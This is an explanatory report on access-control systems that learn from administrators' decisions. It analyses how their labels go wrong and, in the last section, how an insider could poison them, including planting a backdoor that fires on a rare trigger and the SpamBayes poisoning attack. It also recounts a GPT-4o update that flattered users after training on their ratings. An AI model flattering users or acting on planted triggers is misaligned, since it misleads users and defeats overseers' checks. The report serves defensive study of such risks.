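# Feedback poisoning and biased administrator labels in AI access systems that learn from their reviewers

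## How an access system learns from administrators' decisions

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with an organisation's data, tools and accounts. Traditionally, people write the rules and software applies them. Some newer designs use machine learning to make the decisions, and a few of these also learn from the people who supervise them. An administrator approves, refuses or corrects a decision, and the system uses that verdict as an example for later ones. This saves the organisation a lot of rule-writing, but the system may also repeat a false, careless or outdated verdict on many later requests that no human reviews.

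### Requests, roles, attributes and reviews

An access request specifies a user, a resource and an operation, such as a salesperson reading a contract, a maintenance program restarting a server or a contractor exporting the customer database. It usually also includes details such as the time and place.

Organisations mostly write their access rules in terms of roles or attributes. Under role-based access control, an administrator gives permissions to a role, such as accounts clerk, and assigns people to it. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes that person's role, not the rules. Attribute-based access control checks properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances against written conditions. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a department's files that only a user with the job role "sales manager" may open.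 Attributes allow finer distinctions than roles, but someone has to choose them, enter their values and write the rules. Ten yes-or-no attributes already allow 1,024 combinations.

Permissions also become outdated as people move teams, finish projects and leave. Organisations therefore hold periodic access reviews, in which a manager, a resource owner or sometimes the user confirms or revokes each permission on a list. Customers of Microsoft's identity-management product, Entra ID, can repeat these reviews weekly, monthly, quarterly or annually. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes the practice in its catalogue of security controls as *Review of User Privileges*, under which an organisation periodically checks whether the reason for each privilege still holds. Review decisions, like decisions on new requests, are human judgements about who should have access, so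 both can serve as training examples.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a company receives 10,000 access requests a month, of which 300 are improper, meaning that the written policy, correctly applied, would refuse them. A model decides 8,000 requests by itself and escalates the other 2,000 to human administrators because it rates them as risky or has low confidence in its decision. Twenty administrators each review 100 of the escalated requests.

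| Each month | Requests | Improper requests |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | 8,000 | 100 |
| The model escalates to administrators | 2,000 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 |

Escalation helps separate improper requests from proper ones here: one in ten escalated requests is improper, compared with one in eighty of the rest. But the model still decides 100 improper requests without an administrator's review.

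One small group of requests deserves separate attention: contractors who want export rights to the customer database. There are ten of these a month, all improper, and at first the model escalates all ten. A single one goes through the loop like this:

1. The contractor submits the request, and the system collects the attributes that go with it, such as employment type, department, resource and operation.
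2. The model either decides or escalates. It is unsure about this case, so it escalates.
3. An administrator reads the request and refuses it.
4. The system stores the refusal together with the request. This stored decision is a label, and it will serve as a training example.
5. At the end of the month the company retrains the model on its labels, including 2,000 new ones.
6. The next contractor asks for the same rights, and the retrained model meets the request with whatever rule it has drawn from the labels.

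At the last step, the learned rule can change both the model's answer and whether it sends the request to an administrator. After a few months of unanimous refusals, the model's confidence may be high enough for it to refuse contractors without review, which is what the company wants. If the labels had been approvals, the same procedure could have taught it to grant the rights without review. These requests account for only ten of the month's 2,000 new labels, or 0.5 per cent. If the software assigns cases at random, each administrator sees one about every two months, so nobody is well placed to notice that colleagues have begun to answer such requests differently.

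### Weights, rewards and written lessons

Access systems store what they learn in different places, which affects how quickly a label takes effect and whether anyone can read what the system has learned from it.

A neural network stores what it learns in weights, the numerical settings that turn an input into an output. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the written policy with such a network. Its input is raw metadata that an organisation already holds about a user and a resource, such as a joining date or a log of past access. For each operation, it outputs a probability that the user should have that permission, and the system grants the request if the probability exceeds 0.5. The network learned from records of existing permissions, with a fifth held back for testing. On most of the balanced, artificially generated datasets, it granted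 more than 95% of the requests it should have granted and fewer than 5% of those it should have refused. On a real log from Amazon, in which about 93% of the records were grants, it was biased towards granting requests.

No live administrator took part in that experiment. The feedback loop begins when the policy changes, because someone must then adjust the network's weights, either by retraining it or by fine-tuning it, a shorter round of training on new examples. As one source of examples, Nobi and colleagues suggest running the network beside a conventional role-based system and, when the two conflict and the conventional decision prevails, fine-tuning the network on that decision. They warn that fine-tuning can erase earlier learning (catastrophic forgetting) and that human bias or error in the training data can carry over into the network's decisions. They do not expect the network to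 replace conventional access control immediately.

An administrator cannot look up a rule about contractors in a neural network's weights. One study trained a decision tree to imitate such a network, which yielded approximate rules in readable form. It also took 4,581 requests that the network had refused and replaced some of their metadata with values from a request it had granted. Changing the most influential value turned about 5% of the refusals into grants, and changing the second most influential as well turned about a third. A typical refusal therefore depended on several fields at once, which makes a bad learned rule hard to find by inspection. *LLMAC* (2026) also learns from access decisions, but uses a language model. It fine-tunes the open model Mistral 7B on synthetic decisions to return "allow" or "deny" with a written explanation. The explanation is easier to read than the weights,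 but the model generates it from those same weights, and it may not match the rule they contain.

Karimi, Abdelhakim and Joshi (2021), in *Adaptive ABAC Policy Learning*, made the administrator's reaction the thing that the system tries to improve. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher reward. Their running example is a smart home, whose owners can hardly be expert enough to write rules for every lamp, lock and babysitter. At each request, numbered *t*, the system observes a state

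$$s_t = [ua_t,\ oa_t,\ ea_t,\ op_t]$$

which holds the attributes of the user, the attributes of the object, the conditions in the environment and the operation. It then takes one of two actions, permit or deny. The object's owners can check the record afterwards and object. The reward is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, with a weight on each, summed over all owners *w* of the object:

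$$r_t = \sum_{w \in owner(o_t)} \left(\lambda_{TP} TP_w + \lambda_{TN} TN_w - \lambda_{FP} FP_w - \lambda_{FN} FN_w\right)$$

For each owner, exactly one of the four indicators equals 1. *TP* means that both the system and the owner would permit the request, and *TN* that both would deny it. *FP* means that the system permitted a request the owner would have denied, and *FN* that it denied a request the owner would have permitted. The weights λ let a designer make some mistakes count more than others.

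Suppose three people own a front-door lock and the system lets a neighbour open it. Two owners agree and one objects. With every weight at 1, the reward is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the system moves towards letting the neighbour in. Equal weights therefore amount to a majority vote. If the designer raises the weight on wrongful permission to 5, the reward becomes 1 + 1 − 5 = −3, and one objection outweighs two approvals. This looks like a natural defence against one or two bad administrators, but Karimi and colleagues did not test it. In their experiments, each object had one owner and every weight was 1.

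The order of events also differs from the invented company's. The smart-home system acts first, and the owner reviews the decision later or not at all. Since administrators usually give feedback only when they disagree, Karimi and colleagues count an absence of feedback as agreement. This convention, silent agreement, reduces the effort of running the loop, and it treats an unread record the same as one that somebody checked and endorsed.

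Their algorithms are contextual bandits, which observe a result only for the action they take, so they must also sometimes try an action that does not look best. One version chose at random in 1% to 3% of cases. At 1%, the invented company's model would pick at random in 80 of its 8,000 monthly decisions, and about 40 of those picks would go against its own best estimate. Karimi and colleagues accept that the system will inevitably make some wrong decisions while it learns. They suggest keeping the old access rules in force in the meantime, or denying access to sensitive resources by default. They recommend the method only for domains that are not highly sensitive, which would probably exclude a customer database.

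A further component copies each decision to similar cases that the system has not yet encountered. If an owner permits something for a young child, the system records the same permission for a teenager in the same situation, and if an owner refuses a teenager, it records a refusal for the child. This reduced the error rate by at least a tenth wherever the researchers applied it, but it would also spread a mistaken permission. Without that component, the best bandit algorithm deviated from the intended policy in 3% to 11% of decisions on three hand-written smart-home policies, counting from the first decision. An ordinary supervised learner, which is given the right answer every time, deviated in 5% to 14%. Log entries stood in for the owners throughout, so these figures apply to learning from feedback that is always present and always right.

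The third place to keep a lesson is in plain text. A language model reads its instructions afresh with every request, so instead of changing the weights, a company can add a sentence to a memory file, such as "Refuse contractors who ask to export the customer database." The lesson takes effect with the next request rather than after the monthly retraining, and an administrator can read, correct or delete it. How broadly it applies depends on how the model interprets the wording. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) includes a test of this basic arrangement, though without any learning from administrators. A language model receives a five-rule access policy, a block of memory and a request, and must decide from the memory alone. It must deny the request if no grant applies. The policy also ranks the sources of memory entries, so that an entry from the operations console cannot override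 a decision by the security office.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closer to this kind of learning, although their system stored past decisions as examples and did not draw general lessons from them. They asked 205 people to teach an imaginary personal assistant which of their data it might share. The system then showed a language model a person's earlier choices, combined these with the choices of similar people, and predicted the next one. It was right 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% of the time when it was confident. Without any history its accuracy was 66.9%, and adding the history from one to four queries improved that by 10.8%. A few examples can therefore change such a system's predictions considerably, which is worrying if the examples are unsound. However, the participants were deciding about their own data, so there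 was no company policy that could make an answer improper.

### When the model asks a human

All of these designs depend on which cases a human sees. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025), a proposal from the network company Cisco, gives an explicit rule for selecting them. It is designed for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools and may need combinations of permissions that no existing rule covers. The agent states its goal, and a language model acting as judge drafts a set of permissions for that one task and assigns two numbers to the set.

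The system uses two numbers, risk and uncertainty, to decide whether a case goes to a security officer. Each tool has a fixed score for how critical it is, and the judge calculates risk by combining the scores of the tools the task needs, for instance by taking the highest. Uncertainty ranges from 0 to 1, and the designers could estimate it by running the judge several times and measuring how much its drafts differ. If either number exceeds its own threshold, the case goes to the officer. Otherwise the system approves the task and issues a short-lived digital pass.

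Fleming and colleagues give two examples with a risk threshold of 8.0 and an uncertainty threshold of 0.6. In the first, an agent responding to an attack wants to change a firewall rule (risk 9.5) and restore a database from backup (risk 7.0). The combined risk is 9.5 and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75. Both exceed their thresholds, so an analyst has to approve the plan, and the access then lasts about ten minutes. In the second, an agent wants to read the day's sales leads (risk 3.0) and post a count in a chat channel (risk 2.0). The combined risk is 3.0 and the uncertainty is 0.10, so the request goes through without human approval.

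Either condition is enough to trigger escalation. If the invented company escalated on uncertainty alone, the contractors' requests would leave the administrators' queue as soon as the model became sure of its answer, whether or not the answer was right. A fixed risk score of 9 for exporting the customer database would keep all ten requests in the queue every month.

The Cisco proposal reports no measurements and leaves open how to make the uncertainty estimates reliable. The system would log each goal, the drafted permissions, the risk and the uncertainty for auditing and "future model training", but the list does not include the analyst's verdict. A judge trained on that log alone would learn from its own earlier assessments. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) discusses a similar handover for smartphone apps, in which uncertain permissions go back to the phone's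 owner. There, the owner writes a short privacy statement to guide the model, so it has instructions to follow before it has any labels.

### What is on sale and what actually learns

Most commercial products in this area recommend and leave the decision to a person. According to Okta's *Governance analyzer*, the documentation for an early-access feature from the identity-software company Okta, reviewers receive machine-learning recommendations to approve or revoke access. These draw on the following:

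- conflicts with separation-of-duties rules, which stop one person from holding powers that ought to check each other, such as creating and approving the same payment;
- the user's last access, with a warning after 90 days or if it is less recent than the organisation's average;
- earlier review decisions about the same user and resource;
- the way the user got the access, compared with other people who have it;
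- changes in the user's department, cost centre or similar details since the last approval.

A separation-of-duties conflict produces a recommendation to revoke, whatever the other signals show. Okta describes the recommendations as informational and does not say whether reviewers' decisions retrain the model. Past decisions are still used as an input, since an approval in one review can appear as a green tick in the next. This feedback loop is weaker than the one in the invented company, where a decision about one contractor can change the answer for all contractors.

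Microsoft tried something similar with its Access Review Agent. A fixed scoring procedure produced the recommendations, partly from decisions in previous reviews, while a language model wrote the summaries and chatted with the reviewer. Microsoft scheduled the preview's withdrawal for 27 March 2026 and ruled out a general release. SailPoint's *Access Recommendations* compares each user with groups of colleagues who hold similar access. SailPoint's *Recommendations* advertises automatic acceptance for low-risk access, which turns a recommendation into a decision. Veza announced an AI agent for access reviews in early 2026. In the announcement, Help Net Security's *Veza expands platform with AI Access Agents for enterprise identity governance*, the company promises to relieve reviewer fatigue but does not describe the agent learning from reviewers.

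The Cisco judge and the suggestion to fine-tune a neural network on its conflicts with a conventional system are both proposals for systems that would learn from decisions. The smart-home system and the permission assistant did learn from decisions, but they were research prototypes trained on logs and survey answers. An example of a product that takes corrections from working staff comes from a related field: Microsoft's alert-triage agent, which sorts security alerts and does not grant access. Evidence about how the full feedback loop fails in a company's access system is therefore scarce, and much of it has to come from related systems like this one.

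### Four ways for the labels to go wrong

*Feedback poisoning* means deliberately giving a system false or misleading feedback so that it learns a rule the attacker wants. For example, an administrator colluding with a contractor might approve every export request in his queue, hoping that the retrained model will grant later ones automatically.

*Label noise* is error in labels with no consistent direction. For example, an administrator might misread four of her 100 cases, approving two she should have refused and refusing two she should have approved.

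*Systematic bias* is labeling error that consistently favors either approval or denial for a kind of request, person or resource. For example, an administrator might approve every request from the sales department's contractors because the department always has a deadline.

*Policy drift* is a change, announced or not, in what people think a policy permits. For example, in June a company stops letting sales staff copy customer lists to their laptops, but the approvals from January to May stay in the training data.

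All of these look like ordinary log entries, each a request marked "approve" or "refuse". The corrupt administrator and the tired one may leave identical records about the same contractor. Telling them apart requires several similar cases from each, which can take many months to collect when 20 people share ten contractor requests a month.

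## Silence, missing cases and echoed recommendations

The way a learning access system collects its labels can spoil them, even if no administrator is dishonest or unusually careless.

### What silence teaches

The smart-home system of Karimi and colleagues counts silence as agreement, which can do harm because people probably notice some kinds of mistakes more often than others. An employee who wrongly loses access to a file cannot work and complains the same day, but one who wrongly gains access has no reason to mention it, so the mistake remains until somebody reads the log.

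Suppose that, in a group of similar requests, a share *q* is improper. The resource owner notices a wrongful approval with probability *c* and a wrongful refusal with probability *k*. He objects to every error he notices and never to a correct decision. With a single owner and every weight in the reward formula set to 1, the system's reward is 1 if the owner agrees or stays silent and −1 if he objects.

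If the system approves the whole group, it meets an objection only when a request is improper and the owner notices, which has probability *qc*. The average reward per request is therefore

$$(1 - qc) - qc = 1 - 2qc$$

If it refuses the whole group, it meets an objection only when the request was proper and the owner notices. The average reward is then

$$1 - 2(1-q)k$$

Approving earns more as long as *qc* is smaller than (1 − *q*)*k*, which means as long as

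$$q < \frac{k}{c + k}$$

Suppose the owner notices one wrongful approval in ten and nine wrongful refusals in ten, so that *c* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.9. The break-even point is then 0.9, so the system does better by approving the group as long as less than 90% of it is improper.

| Improper share of the group | Approve all, silence counts as agreement | Refuse all, silence counts as agreement | Approve all, owner checks everything | Refuse all, owner checks everything |
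|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.80 | −0.80 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.80 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

This assumes that the learner treats everyone in the group alike. The invented company's ten contractor requests are all improper, so a learner that handled them separately would be in the last row of the table and would still come to prefer refusal, though probably more slowly, because refusing beats approving by only 0.2 points per request instead of 2. But if the learner has no field for employment type, or has not yet learned that the field matters, it will group the ten contractors with, say, 40 sales employees who may properly export the same database. Only 20% of the requests from this larger group are improper. Approving everyone earns 0.96 and refusing everyone earns −0.44, so the learner approves the contractors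 along with the sales staff.

The values of *c* and *k* are invented, and the experiments by Karimi and colleagues cannot provide real ones because no owner in those experiments was ever silent.

Scoring silence as 0 instead of 1 does not move the break-even point, because approving then earns −*qc*, refusing earns −(1 − *q*)*k*, and the comparison comes out the same. A heavier penalty for wrongful approval does lower it. A weight of 5 brings the break-even point from 90% down to 75%, and a weight of 17 brings it to 50%, where it would be if the owner checked everything. But to choose 17, the designer has to know *c*, which the designer cannot get from the log because mistakes that nobody notices are not recorded there.

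A sounder approach is to ask people for an explicit verdict on a random sample of decisions and train the learner only on those verdicts. If the old access system is still running, its decisions can provide feedback with less effort from reviewers, but the learner will also copy the old system's mistakes.

### Cases that nobody sees

The invented company does not rely on silence, but it has a different gap because its labels come only from escalated requests. If a few months of mistaken approvals make the model confident that contractors may export the customer database, it stops escalating their requests. Administrators then have no chance to refuse them, so the old approvals remain the only training data on the subject. If the model instead became wrongly confident in refusing contractors, they would be likely to complain, and the company could notice the error.

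The company could ask its administrators to re-review a random 1% of the decisions that the model makes alone, which is about 80 cases a month, or four for each administrator. But contractors make only ten of these requests a month, so the sample will take ten months on average to include one. By then the model will have granted about 100 exports. There is also about a 30% chance (0.99 to the power of 120) that the sample misses all 120 contractor requests in a year. When an administrator does refuse one, the model will have only that refusal to learn from, alongside months of approvals.

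Statisticians and computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have failed to appear. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a prediction program that scores well on them may do badly on the rest. To compare programs with judges despite the missing outcomes, the paper uses the fact that judges differ in how lenient they are. That method would be of little use in the invented company, because a single model decides which requests skip review and there is no stricter or more lenient decision-maker to compare it with.

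Missing cases can enlarge errors as well as hide them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains how this happens in software that directs police patrols and learns from the crimes that officers then discover. The paper models the software as an urn of red and black balls, with red for district A and black for district B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the software's estimate of district A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer will go there the next day.

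If both districts have the same crime rate, the software still does not learn this. The share of red balls settles at a random level that depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the rates differ slightly, the result is worse. With a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and 11% on a visit to B, the urn in the long run becomes entirely black, and the officer stops going to A. The reason is visible in the probability that the next new ball is red:

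$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

Here *n* is the number of balls for each district and λ is its crime rate. Instead of using only the crime rates, as an accurate learner would, this learner multiplies them by its own earlier findings, so a small lead keeps growing.

Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with estimates of drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California. The district with more crime should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to its share of the crime, but the simulation ended up giving it all of them. Residents' reports to the police reduce this effect, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. When reports and crimes discovered by officers are weighted equally, the researchers' formula gives the higher-crime district about 60% of the patrols. That is much closer to the proportional share, but the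 formula makes the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate.

In an access system, escalating a request corresponds to sending a patrol, and refusing it corresponds to discovering a crime. A model that escalates whatever resembles past refusals will keep finding similar improper requests, and each finding will lead to more scrutiny of such requests. Other requests get less scrutiny, so they look more proper than they are. Complaints from outside the queue, such as one from a customer whose details have leaked, would correspond to residents' reports. Nobody has tested the urn model on access requests, and the parallel is loose because an access model can learn from many attributes, while the urn only keeps a count.

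The proposed correction is to discard crimes discovered in a district at the same rate as the software sends officers there. If it sends them to one district 90% of the time and to the other 10% of the time, it discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. In the urn, the software draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the second one has the other colour. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is then 0.9 × λ × 0.1 and the chance of adding a black one is 0.1 × λ × 0.9, where λ is the crime rate in that ball's district, so any difference between the two chances comes from the crime rates. Ensign and colleagues applied the same filter to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated runs of a year each. The predictions, which had varied widely between runs without settling at the right level,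 now fluctuated around it, although they remained noisy. The researchers warn that the correction may stop working if discovered and reported crimes do not track true crime.

Instead of throwing away refusals, an access system can get the same effect by weighting each label by the inverse of the chance that a human would review the case. A request that was certain to be escalated counts once, while a contractor request that had a 1% chance of re-review counts 100 times. This would give rare refusals more influence, but a hurried verdict on that contractor request would also count 100 times.

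Weighting fails for a group that has no chance of reaching a human, because there are no labels to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail on selective labels even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. The invented company would have this problem. Its model chooses what to escalate from recorded fields alone, so no hidden knowledge distorts the choice, but a group that the model never escalates still gets no labels from escalation. Although slow, the random re-review gives such a group some chance of reaching a human.

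### Recommendations that come back as evidence

An administrator's review of a case helps only if her verdict adds information to the model's own. Many review screens show her the model's recommendation first, which risks *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

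Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how AI suggestions affect the labels people choose. They recruited 410 online workers to tag excerpts from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. The main experiment used 200 excerpts and 20 possible tags, with five workers per excerpt in each condition. Some workers saw only the text, while others also saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as plain text, as text with a notice that an AI had produced them, or already highlighted on the form. A tag counted if at least three of the five workers chose it.

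The workers' majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's tags when the workers saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers accepted rose from 8% without suggestions to as much as 38% with highlighted ones. The number of excerpts tagged with one theme, people who base their decisions on data, rose from four to 19. The suggestions did not save the workers any time, although an extra question about the quality of the suggestions may have slowed them down. Most groups with suggestions reported greater confidence in their answers.

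The researchers then graded GPT-4 against the human labels, as a company might do before trusting a model with more decisions. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model proposes wrong tags or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against workers who had not seen its suggestions, while the same answers scored 0.79 against workers who had seen them as plain text, so the higher score did not reflect a better model. The agreement among workers is misleading too, since five people who have read the same suggestion are not judging independently.

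But themes in a conversation are open to interpretation, and the workers without suggestions often disagreed with one another, so some of GPT-4's tags may have been improvements. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. Their 2,784 participants looked at ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse-gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. They scored participants' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

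Participants caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that were in the right place but broke one of the written rules for what counts. Most improper access requests are of this last kind. The contractor's form contains no typing errors, and the request is wrong only because it breaks the policy.

Deference may not explain the 31%. Every participant saw a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the same mistake without one. On one table, the suggested figure was correct but took specialist knowledge to confirm, and only 21% of participants accepted it, so they were evidently willing to reject the AI's answer. Difficulty may therefore explain much of the failure, and administrators who know their policy well could do better. Schroeder and colleagues express a similar reservation about their own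 workers, who had no connection with the communities they were reading about.

The experiment by Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort. Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The same shift would matter more in access control, where missing an improper request and refusing a proper one rarely do equal harm. A form that requires a written reason only for overriding the model would push administrators towards agreement in the same way. In the experiment, a bonus for the most accurate participants made no consistent difference. Participants with a more favourable attitude to AI missed more errors, although fewer than half of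 all participants had answered the survey that measured attitudes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model wrongly recommends approval for every contractor request. An administrator working alone would refuse 90% of them. When she sees the recommendation, she follows it without further thought 80% of the time and uses her own judgement for the rest. She then approves 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 82% of the requests, instead of the 10% she would have approved alone. The next round of training uses those approvals as human labels, and the model becomes more confident even though most of them only repeat its own recommendation.

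The company can break this loop by hiding the recommendation until the administrator has recorded her own verdict. If doing this for every case takes too long, the company can do it for a random sample and mark those labels as independent, because only they can show whether she actually agrees with the model.

### Scores that share the fault

If silence counts as agreement, the model's error rate may not reveal these problems, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Karimi and colleagues suggest putting the system to work only once its error rate falls below a maximum set by an administrator, such as 15%. Suppose the system approves every request in a group where 90% are improper, and the owner notices one wrongful approval in ten. The measured error rate is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%, which is below the 15% limit.

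A weak system can look good even when every request has a verdict. The most realistic test in the 2021 study used the Amazon log, which the company had released for a public competition. The best two feedback learners' decisions differed from the log on 5.8% of requests, compared with 5.5% for the ordinary supervised learner. Karimi and colleagues call the result very impressive because the feedback learners came so close with less information.

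The learners' low error rates may simply reflect how rarely the log records a denial. OpenML's *amazon_employee_access* (2022), a listing on a site for sharing machine-learning data, counts 32,769 requests, of which 30,872 (94.21%) received one answer and 1,897 (5.79%) the other. The listing doesn't specify which answer was which, but *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, identifies the 1,897 as denials. A program that approved every request would therefore be wrong 5.8% of the time, the same rate as the best feedback learners to the precision reported. The supervised learner would make about 95 fewer errors than that program. Nobi and colleagues reported that 93% of requests were approved, which would make the learners look somewhat better, but the counts support 94.21%.

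This does not prove that the feedback learners approved everything. A learner could reach the same total by catching some improper requests and wrongly refusing an equal number of proper ones, and the study gives no separate error rates for approvals and refusals. But the way one of the two best learners worked does point towards blanket approval. It chose at random for its first ten requests, then acted on what it had learned from them. At the log's rate of denials, there is a 55% chance that ten requests include no improper ones, and the learner could probably learn little from such a sample except to approve.

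The Amazon result therefore gives no evidence that learning from feedback can identify improper requests in a real company. This objection does not apply to the results on hand-written home policies. On a lopsided log, the informative figure is not accuracy but the share of improper requests that the system approves, which is 100% for the program that approves everything. The invented company's log is even more lopsided. Only 300 of its 10,000 monthly requests are improper, so approving all of them would be 97% accurate.

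The Amazon log also records what people decided, not whether they were right. People can approve of poor output, as OpenAI found in April 2025 with a chatbot rather than an access system. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

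OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model generally did well on automated tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to make the model flattering, so its results were likely to favour flattery. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

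OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Access control could have a similar problem. People who ask for access are pleased to get it, so a company that judged its model by their satisfaction, or by a fall in complaints, would be rewarding the model for approving requests. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before each release and to let testers' doubts block a release, even when users in the trial are happy.

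## Deliberate poisoning by insiders

Silent agreement, missing cases and echoed recommendations can all spoil a model's training data without anyone intending harm. An administrator who wants to spoil the data deliberately has an easier task than most people who attack learning systems, because the company has asked him to train the model.

### What an administrator can see and do

The damage a malicious reviewer can do depends on what he can see, label, request and route. He sees the requests in his queue, and often the written policy, the model's recommendations and his colleagues' earlier decisions. This lets him work out which kinds of request the model has low confidence on, and after the next retraining he can check whether its recommendations have changed. His labels carry the same weight in training as anyone else's. As an employee, he can usually submit requests too, or persuade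 somebody else to submit them. In some companies he can also influence who reviews a case by picking from a shared queue, reassigning work or covering for a colleague on leave.

Routing greatly affects how much a dishonest administrator can poison the feedback. In the invented company, software assigns escalated cases at random, so one of the 20 administrators gets about 5% of the contractors' requests to export the customer database. If he approves all of those, his colleagues still refuse the other 95%. Extra requests from an accomplice would not help him, because 19 out of 20 would go to honest administrators and add more refusals. But if he can steer the accomplice's requests into his own queue, he can supply as many false approvals as he is willing to risk.

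The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the labels, the inputs or both. An administrator who only reviews cases can change labels, and with an accomplice he can also shape the requests. According to the survey, changing both labels and inputs allows the most sophisticated and closely targeted attacks.

Outsiders usually control less than insiders. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied an attacker who could write emails but could not control their labels. The recipient correctly marked the emails as spam, and the attack worked through the words in them.

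A thief who steals an administrator's password can label cases, but probably only for a short time and without knowing the company as well as the administrator does. When the company discovers this, it can reset the password and discard every label made since the theft. It has no such cutoff date for a dishonest administrator, who may have labelled honestly for years and may still label 95 cases out of 100 honestly. Any single false approval can pass for a mistake. However, his labels carry his real name, and he could lose his job if he is caught.

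### What he might want

The most obvious aim of poisoning is to open access for a chosen group, such as the contractors. An insider who reviews requests can already grant access by approving them, so if he and his accomplice want one copy of the customer database, one false approval is enough. Poisoning the model is worth the trouble only if he wants something his own approvals cannot provide, such as access that continues after he leaves the company, access for more people than his queue would let him approve, or grants logged under the model's name instead of his.

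A more cautious insider might plant a rule that acts only on a rare trigger, which researchers call a backdoor. The model would keep refusing contractors unless a request contained an unusual detail, such as an obsolete project code, that only he and his accomplice knew about. Large neural networks are well suited to this because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, they have enough capacity to memorise a few poisoned examples without doing noticeably worse on ordinary ones. The survey also cites a method called FLIP that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels, so the attacker doesn't need to be able to write the inputs. A test set that lacks the trigger cannot reveal the rule. A trigger is probably easier to hide in a free-text justification than in a form with four fields and fixed options.

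He might also want to block other people's work, for instance by refusing a rival team's proper requests until the model refuses them by itself. The SpamBayes study is the classic demonstration of this aim, with a contractor who wants to stop a customer from receiving competing bids. SpamBayes, a popular free filter at the time, gave each word *w* a raw spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

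Here *s<sub>w</sub>* is the share of spam messages in the training data that contain the word, and *h<sub>w</sub>* is the same share for legitimate messages. Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 of each, and a competitor's name occurs in ten legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is 0. The contractor sends 100 junk messages containing the name. The name now occurs in 100 of 5,100 spam messages (1.96%) and ten of 5,000 legitimate ones (0.2%), so its score becomes 1.96 / (1.96 + 0.2), or about 0.91. The same 100 messages would raise the score of a common word, one that occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and no spam, only to about 0.05. Poisoning a rare word takes few messages because there are few honest examples to offset the false ones, and the same is true of small groups of access requests.

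In the experiments by Nelson and colleagues, a well-informed attacker kept the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 300 attack messages and a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the message's words still changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A cruder version put a whole dictionary into each attack message, and 101 of these in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. That 1% share is a little misleading as a measure of the attack's size, because at 2% the attack messages contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail. An administrator's label can't have a comparable effect, because it applies to one request with a few fields.

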